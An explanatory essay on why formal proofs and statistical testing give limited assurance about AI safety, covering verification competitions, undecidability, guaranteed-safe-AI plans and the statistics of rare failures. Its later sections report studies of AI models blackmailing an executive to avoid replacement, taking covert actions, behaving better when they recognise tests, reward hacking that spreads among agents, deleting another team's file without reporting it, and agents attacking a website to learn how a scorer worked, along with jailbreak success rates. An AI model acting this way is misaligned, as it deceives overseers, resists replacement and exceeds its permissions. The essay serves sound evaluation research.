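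Newer tools also calculate tighter bounds by using a sloping line for each unit instead of a fixed number. In the example, ReLU(x − 0.5) is never more than (x − 0.4)/2, and ReLU(0.5 − x) is never more than (0.6 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives a bound of 0.1 without any splitting.

### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers enter their verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding an input that violated it. The largest network had 138 million parameters (the numbers learned in training), about 10,000 times as many as one of the collision-warning networks.

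The progress is smaller than the size of the networks suggests, because many of the problems cover only a tiny range of inputs. A typical problem is to determine whether very small changes to the colours of a single picture could change the label the network gives it. Even so, when one researcher gave the winning tool 60,000 such problems about six image classifiers, it failed to solve 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each.

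Language models use a design called the transformer, which is harder to verify. One set of problems in the competition concerns transformers that label photographs. The team that proposed it limited the networks to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and these networks label only about 60% of photographs correctly. Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B has nearly a million times as many parameters.

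The verification tools also make mistakes. The one that came fourth gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked the required evidence. Rounding causes some of the difficulty, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic but computers round. An output very close to a limit can therefore fall on either side of it, depending on the software that runs the network.

### Bounding the probability of a bad answer

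Random sampling is a smaller obstacle to proof than the system's size, because a proof can bound the probability of an unsafe reply. A language model calculates the probability of every possible next token, so a verifier can add up the probabilities of whole replies without sampling any.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that calculates guaranteed limits on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt breaks a rule. The verifier takes the most probable unfinished reply, uses the model to compute the probability of each possible next token, and repeats. Another program checks each finished reply against the rule. Suppose that after some time, replies with a total probability of 70% have passed the check, replies with 12% have failed, and 18% remains unexplored. The chance of a reply that breaks the rule is then certainly between 12% and 30%, and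 more computing will narrow the range.

The team tested five models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, far larger than any network in VNN-COMP. It called a prompt safe if acceptable replies had a probability of at least 90%, a lenient standard that would allow a violation one time in ten. On 300 prompts that asked Llama-3.3-70B to complete computer code, the verifier proved 25 safe and 155 risky, and could not settle the other 120. A regulator could use a proof of risk to block a release.

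Each prompt took about two minutes, even though replies were limited to 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words. The number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length, so faster computers alone won't extend this method to a frontier agent that works for hours and may write many thousands of tokens. For models that reason before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and proved bounds only on the answer that followed each sample.

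### What undecidability rules out

Some people make the stronger argument that no amount of computing could be enough because the problem is undecidable. They usually rely on Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which works by contradiction. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether it ever gives a harmful reply. Take any program P and write a new one that runs P and then, if P finishes, gives a harmful reply to whatever the user asked. The new program gives a harmful reply only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that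 no procedure can determine this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular ones. For example, it's easy to prove that a program that answers every request with "no" will never explain how to make a bomb. A checker can also be useful even if it sometimes answers "unknown", as the tools in VNN-COMP do when they run out of time. If a model can read and write only a limited number of tokens, it has a finite number of possible inputs. Someone could in principle check them all, so the obstacle is the size of the task rather than undecidability.

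*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Turing's result, along with Kurt Gödel's on the limits of formal proof, to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But a system can be unpredictable in some respects and still have provable properties. The core of an operating system can run any program, so some questions about what the computer will do are undecidable. The developers of one such core, seL4, nevertheless proved that its code always follows its specification. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds that Rice's theorem can't in general be used to settle whether a machine has a given trait, such as being moral or contained, so deciding this is not necessarily impossible.

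In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. They propose avoiding this problem by building models only from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, so that each model comes with a proof. Every model would also have to reach a final state after a finite number of steps.

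Melo and colleagues answer the objection from undecidability, but "resolve" in their title overstates the result. They argue that provably aligned systems exist, which doesn't establish that any of them would be as useful as a frontier model. Someone would also have to define "aligned" exactly before proving that even one operation is aligned.

### The plan for guaranteed safe AI

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want to build AI in much this way. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they propose that AI discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof attached. Chips would run only code with a valid proof. The deployed systems would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings Tegmark and Omohundro consider "far too messy" to verify easily. People would still write the specification,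 the exact statement of what the code must and must not do.

A short program can easily check a proof, even one that was extremely hard to find. People could therefore rely on code from an AI they don't trust, as long as the proof passes the check, because even a very clever AI can't prove something false.

Tegmark described a small success in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. Software extracted the method that a neural network had learned for adding numbers and wrote it as a short Python program. The researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the network's training. Tegmark called this a toy example. Most of what people ask a chatbot to do lacks the short, exact definition that addition has.

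*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader plan. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Stuart Russell. Under the plan, the AI can remain an opaque neural network if its developers supply three things, which the table illustrates for a self-driving car.

| Component | What it does | Example for a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings | How other drivers, pedestrians, the weather and the car's own parts may behave |
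| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | Rules of the road and a limit on the chance of a collision |
| Verifier | Proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right | A proof that the chance of a collision stays below the limit |

If conditions fall outside the world model, as they might in a freak storm, the car would switch to a simpler backup system with fewer guarantees, such as coming to a safe stop.

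Dalrymple planned to build something similar at ARIA, a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI agent operate only while a proof showed that the chance of serious harm was below an agreed level. Through this programme, he set out to challenge the common belief that nobody can define real-world safety precisely enough for a proof.

### Writing "harmful" as a formula

Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. If a user asks how much paracetamol to take for a headache, the chatbot might give the usual adult limit of 4 grams a day. This is good advice for most people, but it could injure someone who has liver disease or is also taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. The words are the same in every case, so a formula that refers only to the words can't separate the harmful advice from the good. It would also have to include facts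 about the user's liver and any other medicines they are taking.

The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful. Checking this would require a reliable way to read a model's beliefs from its parameters, which is difficult with an opaque system. People also disagree about what counts as harm. For example, a frank answer about a patient's chances of survival may distress one person and help another to plan.

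Developers can substitute a proxy, a simpler property that usually goes along with the one they want. They could write a rule that the chatbot never recommends more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day, and perhaps prove that it holds. But advice to take two tablets "whenever it hurts" would satisfy the rule and could still lead to an overdose. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. The risk grows as systems become more capable, because a better planner is more likely to find ways to satisfy the proxy without achieving the real aim.

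BEAVER's proofs depend on a proxy too. In its test for toxic language, a reply is acceptable if a program called Detoxify gives it a toxicity score below 0.5. An insult that Detoxify scores below 0.5 therefore counts as acceptable, however rigorous the proof. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification" and that their guarantees apply only to the rule they chose.

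Some important properties are much easier to write down. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues add DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time. They also point out that it can be easier to specify a whole system than one of its parts. For example, engineers can specify that a self-driving car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can state exactly which arrangements of pixels show one.

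### Modelling people and the world

Even with an exact definition of harm, a proof of physical safety would need a model of the system's surroundings. This is Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), which argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world those symbols describe. Engineers formally verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. They proved that certain bugs would not stop the program, but the proof did not cover other failures, such as a short circuit in the computer or a torn parachute. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure on such missions.

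He thinks the most serious AI risks are far harder to model than a landing. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect people, scientists would have to simulate the human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also have to start from detailed measurements of a real body. When Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data came to 1.4 petabytes. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, said proposals of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

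The first commenter on Dickson's Alignment Forum essay calls this a straw man, since the proposals address narrower questions. Proving that a DNA synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens does not require simulating a body. That is a fair answer for known pathogens, but the list would not include a new virus designed by an AI, which is one of the dangers that worry people most.

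Dalrymple and colleagues don't demand a complete model of the world either. Where people's behaviour is too uncertain, the model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the proof then has to cover all of them. This is sound, but if the set includes everything a user might do with a piece of advice, almost no useful advice is provably safe, and with a narrower set, someone will eventually do something the proof doesn't cover.

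They also show how to allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the guarantee holds in the real world with a probability of at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

If the chance of error is 1 in 10,000 per step, the chance of finishing without an error is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. The formula, (1 − ε)^n for n steps, is correct, but using it requires knowing ε, the chance of error per step. Engineers can estimate ε for a power grid from years of records. Nobody can reliably estimate it for an AI system that talks to millions of people, and the system may change how those people behave.

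Some advocates of such proofs answer the charge that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing, where others can dispute them. This is a good reason to build even rough world models, though a proof from rough assumptions provides only rough assurance. They also argue that an AI capable of carrying out a complicated plan to seize power must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the AI would need to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan.

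Omohundro answered Dickson in the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms but drew a different conclusion. He wrote that engineers can design new systems "so that they can be verified", so they don't have to verify existing ones. He also argued that physicists already know all the laws that govern everyday life. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

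Another participant accepted that programmers could one day prove a program secure against attack, but doubted that they could prove it harmless to everyone else. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. To rule this out, the proof would have to include the code of every system the program might contact and define damage for each. This objection is powerful because it involves only software, all of which is in principle available to examine, and no biology or psychology.

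Omohundro then described the more modest aim of protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. A verified water system would resist an intruder even if nobody had proved anything about the intruder. Someone objected that a hostile AI could build its own equipment in a hidden place, and Omohundro agreed that this problem was "potentially huge".

### What cheaper proofs change

ARIA has moved in the same direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled plans to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because ordinary frontier models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and similar infrastructure.

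Nora Ammann, who now runs the programme that Dalrymple started, published a new plan in May 2026. She writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on verification tools, to be used first in cybersecurity. There is a good precedent for this in an American military research programme, where verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. But most of the new work will produce proofs about things that AI makes, such as software and chip designs, and a proof that code is correct doesn't establish that the model which wrote it is safe.

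Such proofs are quickly becoming easier to write. During 2026, AI systems proved several famous open problems in mathematics, and a computer could check many of the proofs. AI is also improving verification tools. Two people at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in VNN-COMP 2026. It settled 3,108 of the main problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers counted no incorrect results from it.

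Dickson argued in 2024 that advances in AI were unlikely to help much with formal verification until it was too late. He was wrong about the writing of proofs, but his objections about the world are still strong, because even a better prover needs an exact statement to prove. Mathematicians had usually agreed on the exact statement of a famous conjecture decades before AI proved it, but no such statement exists for "this model will not help anyone to build a weapon".

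Even for ordinary software, it is easy to prove the wrong theorem. Suppose a programmer asks an AI to write a program that sorts a list of names, with a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and its proof will pass any check. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same names as the input. Dalrymple observes that it is much harder for an AI to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because the proof must cover all cases. This is true when the specification is right, but if it isn't, an AI under pressure to produce a proof may well find the gap.

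Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people will have to read carefully. AI can help by suggesting specifications and looking for cases where two of them differ. But a reviewer who relies on that help needs some reason to trust the AI, and the proof was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

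For a firm that wants to release a model, the most useful proofs will probably concern the equipment around it. In the safety case for a bug-fixing agent, the developer estimated from tests that the sandbox would fail against one escape attempt in a hundred. A verified sandbox could replace that estimate with a proof that no sequence of instructions inside it can open a connection to the outside. The proof would still assume that the hardware works as described, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in their chips. The proof also would not cover the agent's repaired code, which the company allows out of the sandbox and which then runs on customers' computers.

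## What testing can and cannot establish

Developers have to test any property they can't prove. The safety case for the bug-fixing agent used three measured rates, including one attempted break-in per 10,000 tasks. Testers can measure a rate like that fairly easily because the behaviour is common enough to appear in tests. Some failures are too rare to appear in ordinary testing but likely to appear once millions of people use the product. Ruling them out takes a surprisingly large number of tests.

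### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on each request with probability p, and one request has no bearing on the next. It then gets through n requests without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. A flawed model can have a lucky run, so testers work out how high p could be before a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

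After n independent trials with no failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate p is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It relies on the fact that ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small.

Three million clean trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as one in a million. If people held a billion conversations a day with the model, that could mean up to 1,000 failures a day. Most safety tests are far smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that they typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, and 3,000 clean queries would be consistent with up to a million failures a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, testers would need three billion clean trials, equal to three days of use.

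These figures are upper limits, and the real rate may be zero. A single failure in three million trials raises the limit only to about 1.6 in a million. How much the limit matters depends on the harm. People might tolerate a thousand wrong train times a day, but not a thousand sets of working instructions for nerve gas.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would have to run one copy for about 1.14 million years before they could expect to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

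AI developers have an advantage here, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and don't have to wait for customers' questions. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a month in use, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, they could expect to reach the first failure in 16 days. They added that someone must also judge whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it. This is a serious problem for testing language models, because a computer can generate a million answers about chemistry overnight, but only a chemist can tell which of them would help a poisoner.

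In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what an observer can conclude from a clean record. If the observer starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A year without a failure gives only even odds of another such year. The same formula can guide a gradual release. If each stage doubles the total use so far, each stage has a 50% chance of producing the first failure. If a stage adds only a tenth to the total, the chance is 1 in 11. An observer with good independent reasons to trust the system can be more optimistic, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the test.

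Littlewood and Strigini also examined the effect of repairing each fault as it appears. In tests of one command-and-control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

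Self-driving cars pose the same problem on public roads. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the policy research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The table gives the distances for three standards of evidence and the time 100 cars would need to cover them, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

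| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it is similar to human drivers' | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
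| A rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Test drives can therefore provide useful evidence about crashes and injuries, which are common, but almost none about deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers also need other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, and that some uncertainty will remain even then. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, passed 100 million driverless miles on public roads in July 2025, largely by running a taxi service. Much of the evidence about its cars thus came after their release to the public, although Waymo released them gradually, city by city.

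### Why tests of AI models fall short even of these limits

These calculations assume that trials are independent and resemble real use, and that someone notices every failure. A typical test of a language model meets none of these conditions.

Testers often run the same scenario many times to allow for non-determinism, but these repeated runs are not independent of one another. Suppose testers collect three million clean runs by repeating 30,000 scenarios 100 times each. If the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, they effectively have 30,000 trials rather than three million. The upper limit on the failure rate is then one in 10,000, or 100,000 failures a day on the assumed traffic.

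Nobody can read three million transcripts, so testers increasingly use another model to look for failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated in its evaluations. Staff checked the monitor against examples they had identified by hand, but it may still miss some cases, so AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. If a monitor catches only half of the failures, testers need twice as many trials with no detected failures for the same assurance.

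Attackers create a different difficulty because they search for requests that work and share them, rather than choosing requests at random. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to get models to break their rules. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, 4,508 contestants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. Almost three quarters of the contestants never succeeded, so the average is a poor guide to how often a skilled attacker would succeed. In the latest contest, the hardest model to break, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, broke its rules in 0.3% of attempts. At that rate, if attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 of them would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and the average contestant made more than 1,200.

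Even users with no bad intentions can take a model into situations unlike those in the tests, which engineers call distribution shift. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one setting from its reliability in another. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, a 2023 paper by Yong, Menghini and Bach, gives an early example for language models. GPT-4 refused almost all of a set of harmful requests in English. When the researchers translated the requests into Zulu and several other languages with little text online, at least one translation worked for 79% of them, a weakness that an English-only test of any size would have missed.

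The results also apply only to the version tested. AI firms replace their models every few months and adjust them in between, and a repair for one fault can introduce another. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to become confident that a repair has done no harm is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. A strict tester would therefore restart the count with each new version.

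Even if all of a firm's earlier models were safe, the next one may not be. Littlewood and Strigini show that if n products from the same process have all succeeded, and the observer had no prior opinion about the process, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten safe releases would give the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of being safe. A 1 in 12 chance of failure is far too high if failure means a catastrophe. The estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes that the new model is of the same kind as the old ones, and firms release new models largely because they can do things the old ones couldn't.

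Finally, as Baronchelli warned, tests of single agents may not predict how a group will behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's work, 34% of agents still cheated.

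In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A tester who looked only at agents without such neighbours would have recorded the 2% and missed most of the problem. Cheating was easy in these experiments, so the percentages won't carry over to ordinary work, but the effect of a cheating neighbour is too large to ignore. It also fits the attack on Hugging Face in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how agents that were supposed to be isolated pooled their work and reached milestones none of them could have reached alone.

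### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a car on a test track, a language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested and behave more carefully during the test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests and which came from real use. They scored the answers by how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83%, and people scored 92%. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats, which is unfortunate because agents can do more damage than chatbots.

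There is good evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where they learned from emails that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. This is a correlation, and something else about those runs might explain part of the difference.

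*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, comes closer to establishing a cause. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding what it had done. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was probably being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model believed it was being tested and more common if it didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, so the measured fall may overstate the improvement in actual use by an unknown amount.

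Counting how often a model mentions being tested isn't enough to measure how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model in September 2025, reports such remarks in about 13% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that were related to this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. GPT-6 Astra, which is much more capable than these 2025 models, often seemed to recognise AISI's simulations.

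The rule of three shows what this can do to a test result. Assume the worst case, in which a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the tests, and the monitor catches a share d of the failures, then n clean trials give a limit of

$$p < \frac{3}{n\,d\,(1-a)}$$

If three million trials show no failures, but the monitor catches only half of failures and the model recognises nine tests in ten, the trials count as only 150,000. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from one in a million to one in 50,000, or 20,000 failures a day at a billion uses a day. If the model recognises every test, testing provides no information about its behaviour in use. Testers can estimate how many failures the monitor catches by planting known ones, but they have no comparable way to establish how many tests the model recognises.

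There are theoretical reasons to expect AI systems to keep breaking safety rules despite training. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns points for completing tasks and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose breaking the rule earns 10 extra points, the penalty is 50, and the monitor catches one violation in ten. The average penalty is 5 points, which is less than the gain, so training favours breaking the rule. Baum argues that further training on good behaviour may not solve this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to obey the rules in one and ignore them in the other. The paper analyses incentives and doesn't measure how often real models do this.

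Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that treats a test as a game may attack a target it would leave alone in real life, much as people commit crimes in video games. A bad result from an obviously artificial test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, but a developer would be unwise to dismiss it, because a model can also treat a real system as a simulated one.

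### How to read a cheating rate

Tests are much better at finding common faults. By the rule of three, 300 independent trials have a 95% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in 100 requests, and 3,000 trials will usually expose one that occurs once in 1,000. Testing succeeded in this way when OpenAI discovered that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions.

Gray Swan's cheating figures show that one can learn a lot from a fairly small test, but also that it is easy to read too much into the result. The company gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

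| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The 0.8% cheating rate comes from scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, which are not a random sample of what customers ask agents to do. Multiplying it by a million daily tasks to predict 8,000 cases of cheating would therefore be a mistake. The true rate could be far lower if most real tasks offer little opportunity to cheat, or far higher if an agent works beside others that cheat.

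Very different agents can also have the same average cheating rate. One agent might have a 4% chance of cheating in every scenario, while another always cheats in one scenario out of 25 and never in the rest. The second agent would be useless to a customer whose work resembles that one scenario, though other customers would find it honest. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment (the simulated workplace in which a scenario takes place) as well as the average, so buyers can check the environment closest to their own work.

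The difference between the two agents also affects the margin of error. Faisal reports that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, which means at least 125 runs per model. With 125 runs, the margin would be about 3.4 percentage points either way for the first agent, but about 8 points for the second, because its five repeats all come out the same and add no information. More repeats would narrow the first margin, but only new scenarios can narrow the second. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended that testers allow for such clusters of related questions. Doing so made the standard error, the usual measure of a result's uncertainty, more than three times as large on some popular tests.

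Gray Swan publishes margins of error. For Claude Opus 5.5, the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so on these scenarios the model might cheat as rarely as once in 83 runs or as often as once in 13. With intervals this wide, the gap between 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol is weak evidence that Astra cheats less. The fall from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 is probably real, since the older model's rate lies far above the newer one's interval and both models faced the same scenarios. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large for any plausible error to explain.

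Comparisons like these are the most dependable results of testing, because many of the flaws in a test affect both models in much the same way. Evaluation awareness is an exception, because if the newer model is better at recognising tests, its score can improve while its behaviour in use stays the same. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, which removes one reason scores can rise without real improvement. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

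### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Hydrologists use about a century of records to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in 1,000 years. They use a branch of statistics called extreme value theory to study how the largest floods grow with the length of the record, and then extend the pattern. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, applied the same idea to language models.

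An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. Jones and colleagues instead estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour on any one attempt. A query that the model refuses every time in an ordinary test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous answer. Like BEAVER's team, the researchers used the model's token probabilities to calculate how likely it was to write a particular harmful answer, so they could detect such a risk without making a million attempts and before any failure had occurred.

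They then looked at how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries increases. If p is the probability for a query, they calculate the score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and find that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The table shows an invented case in which the number of zeros in the odds halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

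| Number of queries | Highest chance that any one of them elicits the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failure. But according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces a failure about one time in ten.

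To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared the forecasts with results from much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Of their forecasts for the single most dangerous query, across all settings, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates because they could lead a firm to release a model it should have held back.

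An error of a factor of ten is large, but a rough warning is still far more useful than knowing only that a small test found nothing. The method's assumptions are a bigger problem. It requires that the queries in use come from the same source as those in the test, so it doesn't account for distribution shift. It also assumes that attackers don't adapt, but real ones change their approach when a request fails. The line is based on ten points, so an unusual test sample can tilt it. The researchers checked it only up to 90,000 queries, on models from 2024. Extending it to a billion conversations a day would take it more than 10,000 times further.

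*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success with 309 questions, each worded in 25 ways. Risk predictions based on 30% of the 7,725 queries closely matched the results for the other 70%. But all the queries came from the same pool, so this doesn't establish how well the method would work on new kinds of requests.

Firms could use such forecasts to decide which faults to repair before release and how quickly to give more people access to a model. They could also publish each forecast and compare it with what happens afterwards, as weather services do. If a firm's forecasts had been right for several models, its next forecast would deserve some trust, although the new model might still behave differently than predicted.

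### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts with Yoshua Bengio as chair, was published in February. It describes an "evaluation gap", in which a model's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards. The report also found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed until the public had access to it.

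Five months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The scores alone gave no reason to suspect an attack, and METR's investigators had to read the agents' messages and reasoning to find out what had happened. They spent six days doing this at OpenAI's offices, because the company holds those records and outsiders need its permission to see them.

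## What research has achieved and whether it needs released products

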